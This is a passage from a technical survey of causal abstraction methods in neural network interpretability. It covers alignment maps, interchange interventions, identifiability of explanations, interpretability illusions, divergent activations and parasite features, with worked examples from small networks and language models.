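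Geiger and colleagues, in their philosophical paper on computational explanation, accept the theorem but are less troubled by it. They adopt a view of causation on which a good explanation identifies what one could change to get a different result. The proof does this for any suitable algorithm by specifying how to change the network's activations so that the output changes as if someone had set one of the algorithm's variables and left the others alone. They suggest that this could count as a positive finding, like theorems showing that any agent with a certain kind of successful behaviour must have a certain internal structure.

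They also describe a circuit that makes their position harder to accept. It has the four inputs of the hierarchical equality task and two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, but nothing depends on it. D₂ is the answer to the whole task. The circuit calculates D₂ directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output.

We can translate the circuit into the usual algorithm, which compares B₁ with B₂, by defining B₁ as D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. This translation is invertible and gives the right values, but intervening on B₁ requires changing more than D₁. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ so that it compares only the last two inputs, because changing D₁ alone would leave the output as it was.

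Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm, but they are inclined to say that it does, at least if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. Their own, more practical doubt is that the required interventions may be too complex for anyone to find or carry out, in which case the recipe gives control only in principle. They cite the difficulty Sutter and colleagues had in finding maps, but that difficulty was mainly with the algorithm that copies the first object, since the other maps were not hard to learn.

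The two readings are compatible because one describes what an experimenter can do to a network and the other describes what the network does by itself. But the control is less useful than it sounds, since anyone could already produce either answer in the lookup table by setting the first unit to 0 or 1. The map adds a label to each setting, and writing the labels requires running the algorithm. An experimenter can use the labels to make the network behave as if it followed the algorithm, but they don't explain how the network gets its answers without intervention.

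### The earlier dispute about probes

Researchers had faced much the same problem with *probes*. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network may well encode the variable, but if only a powerful one does, the probe might have learned the task itself, using the activations as little more than a copy of the input.

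The theorem shows that this problem also arises with interventions if the alignment map is powerful enough, since the map can do the calculation itself and then pass the network whichever activations produce the right answer. Interventions had seemed to avoid the problem because the network has to respond to the changed activations. According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute about probes was never resolved. The restrictions that people now propose for alignment maps closely resemble ones from that dispute.

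Requiring the map to be linear does exclude the lookup table, and it gave the most sensible results on Pythia. In the model with 410 million parameters, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while IIA with an eight-layer reversible network was almost perfect from the start. Researchers in both neuroscience and machine learning usually defend linearity on the grounds that later parts of a system can easily use linearly readable information. Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a large pretrained language model.

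However, we can't test whether networks encode variables linearly if we assume that they do. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of their Pythia results, but say they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps learn part of the task. A linear map is restrictive only when there is enough data. A linear readout of 4,096 activations can fit any true-or-false labels on up to 4,097 inputs, provided the activation vectors are in general position. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system, so linearity may suit artificial networks better than brains.

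A researcher could allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. Work on probes has done this in several ways, including plotting accuracy against complexity and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. For Pythia, such a plot would show that the trained model needs a simpler map than the untrained one, since reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training.

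It is difficult to decide how much to penalize a mapping for its complexity. Suppose one algorithm scores 90% with a linear map and another scores 99% with a four-layer reversible network as the map. The theory of causal abstraction does not determine which algorithm better describes the network being studied, and a different measure of complexity could reverse their ranking.

Comparing the result with a control that should fail avoids part of this problem. Hewitt and Liang did this for probes by measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and Sutter and colleagues report that others have since applied the method to interventions. Untrained networks can also serve as a control, as they did in the original DAS study. If a kind of map scores 100% on both the trained and the untrained model, as the eight-layer reversible networks did, its score is no evidence about what the model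 has learned. If it scores much higher on the trained model, training must have changed something that the map depends on. This comparison doesn't require a penalty for complexity, but it can't show that the algorithm is the right one.

**Generalization to new inputs.** The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on inputs that weren't used to build it. If we gave the small network a fifth input, our lookup table would have no entries for it. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalization should play a central role, and Geiger and colleagues also give it great weight.

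The failure with new names shows that such a test can expose a map that has learned too little. But the result depends on which inputs the researcher holds back, since the same maps passed with new sentences and familiar names. Passing also does not show that the network does the calculation. Researchers routinely tested probes on new data too, and a probe that had properly learned to identify parts of speech would have passed. An alignment map could likewise learn a general rule for finding the giver in a sentence. It would then work with new names even on an untrained model, because the activations still determine which names the sentence contains and in what order. Repeating the new-name test on an untrained model would reveal this.

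## Whether a network has one correct high-level description

Two mappings can both pass the tests and still give different descriptions of a network. For example, we can describe the hidden layer of the XOR network as counting the inputs that are on, or as recording whether the inputs differ. This difference is harmless because the count determines whether the inputs differ, so the second description is the first with some detail left out. It is more troubling if two descriptions disagree about what the system computes.

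### Two valid groupings of the same voltages

The philosopher Oron Shagrir discusses a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe the device in binary, we have to group the middle voltage with one of the others:

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low (0) | Middle grouped with high (1) |
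|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The device computes AND under the first grouping and OR under the second. Both groupings are valid because the cells of the inputs always determine the cell of the output. Grouping low with high would not be valid, because two low inputs give a low output but a low and a high input give a middle one.

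Relabelling an ordinary logic gate can also turn AND into OR, but this only swaps the 0 and 1 labels on the same two groups of voltages. In Shagrir's device, low is 0 and high is 1 under both groupings, but the groupings differ in which voltages count as the same.

Both descriptions are simplified versions of the one with three voltages, but neither is a simplified version of the other. Together they recover the three voltages, because low is 0 under both groupings, high is 1 under both, and middle is 0 under one and 1 under the other. Any two valid groupings of a system's whole states can be combined into a valid description that includes both, because if each description predicts its own next state, the pair predicts the next pair.

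So the two descriptions never make conflicting predictions about the voltages. The conflict arises for someone who needs a single answer to whether the device computes AND or OR, perhaps because they think a system's computation determines what kind of mind it has. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which one the device computes.

### Trying every candidate in a small network

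Interpretability researchers usually want to know a network's intermediate steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether their standard tests single out one explanation of those steps. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, a method of explanation is identifiable if its tests never accept two incompatible explanations. The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

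The experiments use networks so small that a computer can try every candidate. One network has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR perfectly. With two inputs and one output, it has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to check. The experiments test two common strategies:

- Look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then look for logic gates that match the activations of its units.
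- Choose an algorithm, and then look for groups of units that match its variables under interchange interventions.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first strategy, many circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations as logic gates. With the second, the search tried only two algorithms for XOR, but both reached an IIA of 100%, and each matched more than one set of units.

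The hand-built XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its first hidden unit is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on, and its second is 1 only if both are on. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", the first unit computes OR, and the output is "OR and not AND". If we count only 1 as "true", the first unit computes XOR, and the output copies it. Both interpretations fit the activations on all four inputs.

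An interchange intervention can separate these two interpretations. With base [0, 0] and source [1, 1], copying the first unit's value from the source changes it from 0 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 2. If we count any positive output as "true", this agrees with the first interpretation, in which OR has become true and AND is still false. Under the second interpretation, the unit was false before and after, so the output shouldn't have changed. But the two algorithms with perfect IIA had already passed this kind of test, so interventions can't always separate competing interpretations.

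Some of the multiple explanations in these results may be harmless. If a network copies a value unchanged from one layer to the next, the same variable has two locations, and a researcher who finds it in either layer is correct. Under the definition of incompatibility, these are still two conflicting explanations. Finding two algorithms is more serious, because they give different accounts of the steps the network goes through.

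It is hard to say how far this extends to larger networks. XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A harder task would give it more, but a larger network also has far more groups of units that might match it by chance.

The paper discusses three responses. Researchers could accept several explanations, provided each one helps to predict or control the network. If they think understanding requires a single explanation, they could adopt stricter criteria. Or they could require an explanation to pass several complementary kinds of test. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, since having two ways to correct it is no worse than having one, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers.

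### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Two networks trained on the same data may store the same variables in different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which changes of coordinates preserve a constructive abstraction whose groups of coordinates, called *blocks*, are already known. They prove that a change is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks only if it never mixes one block with another. It may rearrange the information inside a block in any invertible way, and it may move coordinates to new positions as long as we keep track of which block they belong to.

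Suppose x₁ and x₂ are bits, each in its own block, and we switch to the coordinates y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, since y₁ XOR y₂ gives back x₁. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both y₁ and y₂, and y₂ is also used to read x₂, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

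A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the blocks are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the high-level variables are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. If we replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃, the two copies of x₃ cancel and both high-level variables keep their values. The same change would break an abstraction that kept all the information in each block.

If we treat each voltage in Shagrir's device as a block, the theorem applies equally to the AND description and the OR description, so it rules out neither. It also assumes that we already have the right blocks. Other theorems show how to recover blocks from data, but they need assumptions about where the data came from, for example that each block makes a separate contribution and the contributions add up. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this for the text that a language model learns from.

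Researchers can check more narrowly whether a map that keeps the blocks separate translates one trained network's activations into another's. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, using synthetic data with the additive form. Of ten autoencoders, only four reconstructed the data well enough to compare with a reference model. For these four, matching blocks gave translation errors between 0.002 and 0.006, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Pairing the blocks the other way gave errors of about 1. Transferring interventions from the reference model to the four autoencoders gave errors of at most 0.012, not much above the ordinary reconstruction errors of about 0.008.

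Someone still has to find the high-level variables. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) propose a method that doesn't need a candidate algorithm. They assume that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that these factors then form a valid high-level model. To recover the factors, they use the pattern of influences. In this example, 1 means that the variable on the left influences the one at the top:

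| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can produce this pattern. Factor P depends on x₁ and x₂ and influences y₁ and y₂, while factor Q depends on x₂ and x₃ and influences y₂ and y₃. Since x₁ feeds only P, its row shows exactly which outputs P influences, and the row for x₃ shows the same for Q. Similarly, y₁ depends only on P and y₃ only on Q, so their columns show which inputs each factor depends on.

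Saulus and colleagues call x₁, x₃, y₁ and y₃ *anchors*. They prove that if we know the number of factors and every factor has an anchor on both sides, the pattern of influences determines how the factors are connected, except for the order in which we list them. Unlike constructive abstraction, this allows a variable such as x₂ to contribute to more than one factor.

Without anchors, the problem can have several solutions. Suppose x₁ influences only y₂ and y₃, x₂ influences only y₁ and y₃, and x₃ influences only y₁ and y₂. Three factors could each carry the value of one x, or each determine one y, and both arrangements give the same pattern of influence.

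Running the method on a trained network can't confirm that the network has anchors, because the method searches only for solutions that have them. Inspecting the weights can't confirm it either, because every unit in a fully connected network feeds every unit in the next layer. Anchors can appear only after someone decides which influences are too weak to count.

To try the method on real networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five networks to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 units. The obvious algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3, and adding up the digits helps with the second check. They fitted three factors to the 96 activations and measured how strongly any factor depended on each concept, using a score from 0 to 1 that also detects nonlinear relations:

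| Concept | Best score, averaged over five networks |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 |

The evidence is good only for divisibility by 2. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that recorded only evenness would score about 0.45 for divisibility by 6. The sum of the digits scores barely higher than one of the controls. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the network solves the task some other way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. They have not yet tested whether intervening on the factors changes the network's behaviour, so the high score for evenness doesn't show that the network uses that factor.

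### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Checking whether two networks use the same algorithm may be easier than identifying that algorithm. If researchers found that a small network works the same way as a large one, they could study the small one instead. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

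The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. It then tests whether two variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other network. Variants resemble each other to the extent that a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If the networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be closer to each other only about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If they are always closer to each other, congruity is 0.

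Sun and Toneva first tested this on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to find duplicates. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

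They then compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that models in the Pythia family share one circuit for this task and that two GPT-2 models share a different one. Congruity scores fit this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Models in a family also have similar designs and training, which might make their activations alike whatever algorithm they use. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the transformers in the first test differed in architecture even when they shared an algorithm.

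The comparison has a definite answer only after someone chooses the level of detail and the permitted alignment maps, and nothing in a trained network can show whether those choices are correct. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if every map is allowed, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues makes the comparison uninformative. Sun and Toneva's theorems also assume that the two networks give similar outputs, which is easy to measure, and that a network's activations preserve the relevant differences between circuits, which is much harder to establish. Although the method doesn't require an algorithm, it does require knowing which parts of each network matter for the task, and the search of small XOR networks found many equally good ways to pick those parts.

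### Rejecting invalid descriptions

A test that can't single out one description may still be useful if it reliably rejects bad ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with accepted high-level descriptions. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the 6502 processor. For each one, they also made invalid versions by altering the system, the description or the mapping.

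Measures based on interventions did best. Measures that only compared outputs or checked what information the internal states contained often missed invalid descriptions. IIA also had trouble, detecting only two errors in six experiments designed to expose subtle ones.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure, the *causal abstraction error*, which detected all six errors. It sets one or more high-level variables to random values, makes a matching change to the low-level system, and averages the difference between the results. It also randomizes low-level variables that the high-level description leaves out. Versions without this step missed two of the six errors.

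Putting random values into the omitted variables assumes that they have no effect, but constructive abstraction doesn't require this. In the hand-built equality network, the second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, but the output depends on it. Random values there would change the network's answers, so the measure would show an error even though the abstraction is valid. To avoid this, a researcher would have to add variables for that layer to the algorithm.

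About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid descriptions, but detecting rare errors takes more. If a description fails on one intervention in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Researchers can use this measure on a trained network because they can set any unit to any value, but they have to supply the mapping themselves. Méloux and colleagues say that a mapping can have a low error just because someone made it complicated enough. The error also can't be used to choose between simple mappings that are both valid. For Shagrir's device, for example, it is zero for both AND and OR.

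## Interventions that produce the effect they seem to reveal

An interchange intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. The network may then give the predicted answer by a route that it doesn't use on ordinary inputs. In that case the mapping predicts the result correctly, but the intervention created the mechanism that the researcher thinks it revealed. Banning nonlinear alignment maps doesn't prevent this, because it can also happen with a rotation, which is linear.

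### A direction with no effect joined to one with no signal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input but doesn't affect the output, so its direction is *causally disconnected*. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so its direction is *dormant*.

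Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activations that lies in that direction. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched along unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, patched along unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, patched halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
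| Base, patched along unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between them works perfectly for every base and source. The difference in unit 1 between base and source determines how far the patch moves the activations, and because the direction weights both units equally, half of that movement goes into unit 2. Unit 3, which normally determines the output, keeps its base value.

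Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must name the recipient. Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that components in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a small feedforward network, seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 hidden units, but a weight matrix reduces their activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on later computation.

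They used DAS to find one direction in these hidden units that seemed to hold the order of the names. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces GPT-2's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% means that it now prefers the wrong one:

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All the hidden units of the MLP | −8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
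| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped GPT-2 give the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that later weights don't pass on eliminated most of this effect, as we would expect if that part supplied the signal while a nearly dormant part changed the output.

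The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues found that a small change to one weight matrix can replace a fact in a language model, even when the matrix is in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so a successful edit might also work by activating a dormant direction.

### Whether this is an illusion

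Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A network's earlier layers determine the directions in which its activations vary, and there is no reason to expect these to avoid every direction that later weights ignore. A faithful representation can therefore lie partly in ignored directions, and an intervention that uses them is not wrong for that reason alone.

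To show that the test can reject a good direction, they apply it to unit 3 of the small network. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves the vector [0, 0.4, 0.2]. By their calculation, patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore classify the direction as illusory, even though it obviously carries the signal.

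The 20% depends on leaving the vector shorter than unit length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes it. However, the slanted direction between units 1 and 2 leaves a vector that points the same way, so it passes too. The test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, which supports their broader objection. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where 768 directions can affect later layers instead of one.

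Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network. If we rotate the hidden units, the slanted direction can take the place of unit 3, and one of the other two directions becomes disconnected and the other dormant. In GPT-2, however, a rotation like this would have to mix the activations of separate components. Makelov and colleagues also find it implausible that the MLP really holds two copies of the name order whose effects cancel, because their argument suggests that almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

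The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failed search, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had addressed this kind of objection in their original paper, arguing that several components contribute to the choice of name, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. If patching each of three components removed half the preference, patching all three would change the answer. A researcher using IIA would have avoided this mistake, but many studies of language models rank components by changes in preference and could have wrongly included the MLP.

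### Patching can leave the usual range of activations

An intervention can take a network outside its normal range by activating dormant units or by combining active ones in unusual ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

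Rotating the coordinates first doesn't help, because a disc has the same shape in every direction. The paper proves that the only convex shapes safe for every swap are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. If two variables are correlated in the data, some combinations are missing, and swapping one variable will eventually produce them.

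The paper then measured this *divergence* for three methods on language models. One method adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third is Boundless DAS on the price test. The paper used the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

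Divergence can be harmless. It can't affect the output if later weights map the change to zero, or if later layers use only the sign of a variable and the patch changes only its size. But whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out in a weighted sum doesn't affect a claim about the sum, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what each weight contributes.

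An example from the paper shows harmful divergence. A network receives four activations, a, b, c and d, and computes three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5), u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if any of its three units, u₁, u₂ and u₃, is above 0. Inputs of class A produce [1, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 1, 1, 0], and inputs of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1, 1]. The average for A minus the average for B is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this to the first B vector gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], which sets u₁ and u₂ to 0 and u₃ to 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only because of u₃, which is 0 for every natural input. If we move the altered vector to the nearest mixture of the two A vectors, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], all three units are 0 and the network no longer answers "A".

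Some changes in behaviour appear only in contexts other than the one tested. The paper extends this network with a context signal that favours a third answer, C. With the paper's weights, natural activations lead to C only if the signal is above 1.25, whereas the altered activations lead to C above 0.75. An experimenter who used only signals below 0.75 would see a perfectly successful patch. No one can test every context, so the paper recommends varying the context and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

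### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Researchers can also reduce divergence during training. The algorithm specifies the value that every variable should have after a successful intervention, so researchers can average the natural activations from inputs that produce those values. The *counterfactual latent loss* penalises the distance and the angle between the patched activations and this average.

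When the paper added a small amount of this penalty to Boundless DAS on the price test, divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same. In a test on artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty for individual variables replaced the usual training loss. Divergence along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.999 with the new one. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for about 73% of the variation in IIA on new classes.

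These results are a practical reason to prefer interventions with low divergence, although the artificial task was very simple. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small change can still activate a hidden route. The penalty also requires the researcher to trust the algorithm when choosing which natural activations to average.

### Parasite features

In the GPT-2 illusion, the direction that changes the output is normally dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe mappings that can combine two directions that the network normally uses, but for unrelated purposes, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They call the resulting variable a *parasite feature* and regard the earlier illusion as a special case.

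Their example is a language model that makes verbs agree with subjects in number. They add a unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. They then propose an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Suppose the gender unit is −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman". Another coordinate encodes number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the model uses a plural verb if this coordinate is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Patching either coordinate alone from "the woman" into "the man" leaves the verb singular. But patching along the direction at 45° to both coordinates raises each of them by 3, which gives (0, 2). The model now uses a plural verb, as the absurd algorithm predicts.

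This needs a strong gender signal. If the gender unit took the values −1 and +1, both coordinates would rise by only 1, leaving number at exactly 0. Sutter and colleagues prove a general version for rotations under two conditions. On each side of the midpoint, the gap between the two groups of inputs must exceed the largest value on the output direction plus the value needed to determine the output. States within each group must also be similar enough that patching between them doesn't change the answer. In their proof, they patch along the difference of the two directions, but they should use the sum, because the difference would move number to −4 in this example.

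A linear map that isn't a rotation can produce this effect with weaker signals. With gender at −1 and +1, we can describe each state by two new coordinates, gender and "number minus gender". For "the man", at (−1, −1), these are −1 and 0. If we change gender to 1 and keep the other coordinate at 0, number also becomes 1. The result, (1, 1), is the ordinary state for "the women", so the patch changes the verb by changing number, without any divergence.

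The choice of test pairs matters. Patching one feminine sentence into another changes neither coordinate, so the model still uses "is", but the absurd algorithm requires "are". The algorithm is therefore not strictly an abstraction of the model. The agreement experiment tested 50 new minimal pairs and measured how far a patch shifted the odds between the verb forms. Sutter and colleagues included same-gender pairs in training, but with "no change" as the target instead of the algorithm's answer. Their proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answers before any intervention, which is reasonable for their other main task, addition, but false for agreement.

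### Parasites in language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates. In pythia-1b, this combination produced the absurd agreement pattern more strongly than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best combination multiplied the odds of the requested verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied them by more than 12, and adding the linear map didn't help.

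That algorithm is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to reveal such a variable, but with the slightly more flexible map, they found directions that changed the answer as predicted.

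Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to use the carry to change the answer by an amount other than 10. For every amount from 1 to 9, the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Ordinary addition never involves adding 7 for a carry, so a high score for adding 10 is little evidence that Llama has a carry variable that adds 10 to the answer.

Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. The subspace therefore seems almost unnecessary for addition, although other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Llama might still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

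Another check is to move activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and record the model's output at each. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural inputs were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the two parasites, the inputs formed two separate groups, but moving activations from one group to the other didn't change the answer. The answer changed only when activations moved at right angles to the direction between the groups.

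Whether a feature is parasitic depends on whether its two directions are independent in the model, but Sutter and colleagues have no exact definition of independence. They think either of two conditions is generally sufficient. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number. The second is that the directions don't interact inside the model, so moving along the direction that separates the inputs doesn't affect where the output changes. The first condition is easy to apply to the agreement task, but in the addition task, carrying and the tens digit are clearly related. The case against the carry variable therefore rests on the experiments, which makes it less certain.

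### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Patching the whole state from "the woman" into "the man" would leave the verb singular, because both subjects have the same number. The 45° direction had an effect only because the patch left out the rest of the difference between the two states. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In this example, the direction raises number by 3 and the rest of the difference lowers it by 3, for a total of 0.

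Tanyel and Ayvaz propose whole-state patching as a reference because it involves no training. Patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. When they patched the last state before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B as it judged film reviews, the DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. The usual training loss keeps rewarding a stronger effect even after the patch has produced the right answer. When they changed the loss to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

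A direction that scores higher than the whole component containing it may still be in the right place. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream, where other evidence suggested the name signal should be. It scored 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole residual stream at that point. Unlike the direction in the MLP, it kept most of its effect, still scoring 127.5%, after they removed the part of it that lay in ignored directions. Training may have exaggerated the effect of a direction that GPT-2 uses.

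### Which checks address which failures

The examples show where each check works and where it can fail:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part that later weights ignore | The direction in GPT-2's MLP | A parasite that gets its signal from something the model uses for another purpose, such as gender for "he" and "she" |
| Compare with patching the whole state | The direction in GPT-2's MLP and the absurd agreement rule | The slanted direction in the three-unit network, which has the same effect as the whole |
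| Measure distance from natural activations | Silent units and combinations that never occur | The patch that turns "the man" into "the women" |
| Remove the subspace and repeat the task | The supposed carry variable in Llama | Variables with a backup elsewhere |
| Record the output across the subspace | Inputs that differ in one direction while the output changes in another | Effects that depend on coordinates outside the subspace |
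| Train the same kind of map on an absurd target | Maps flexible enough to connect unrelated directions | Whether a particular direction is the one the model uses |

Passing all these checks would still be indirect evidence, because each one only rules out a way of being wrong. Makelov and colleagues also had more direct evidence for the name signal. Without training on GPT-2's answers, they calculated which direction in the residual stream would most strongly shift the attention of the components that copy names. Patching along this direction scored 111.5%, and 106.5% without the ignored part. They could do this calculation only because earlier work had identified the components that use the signal, which nobody has yet done for most variables in large models.

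## From a valid abstraction to a representation

When a group of units or a subspace matches a variable in an algorithm, researchers often say that the network represents the variable there. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A vehicle is an internal state that carries information which the system uses.
2. A system uses a state's information if the state plays a certain causal role in what the system does.
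3. A valid abstraction identifies the states that play such roles.
4. So a valid abstraction locates vehicles.

Geiger and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a group of units inherits the content of the high-level variable it matches. The idea is attractive because experiments could then answer a philosophical question about representation.

### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for whether a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

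- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
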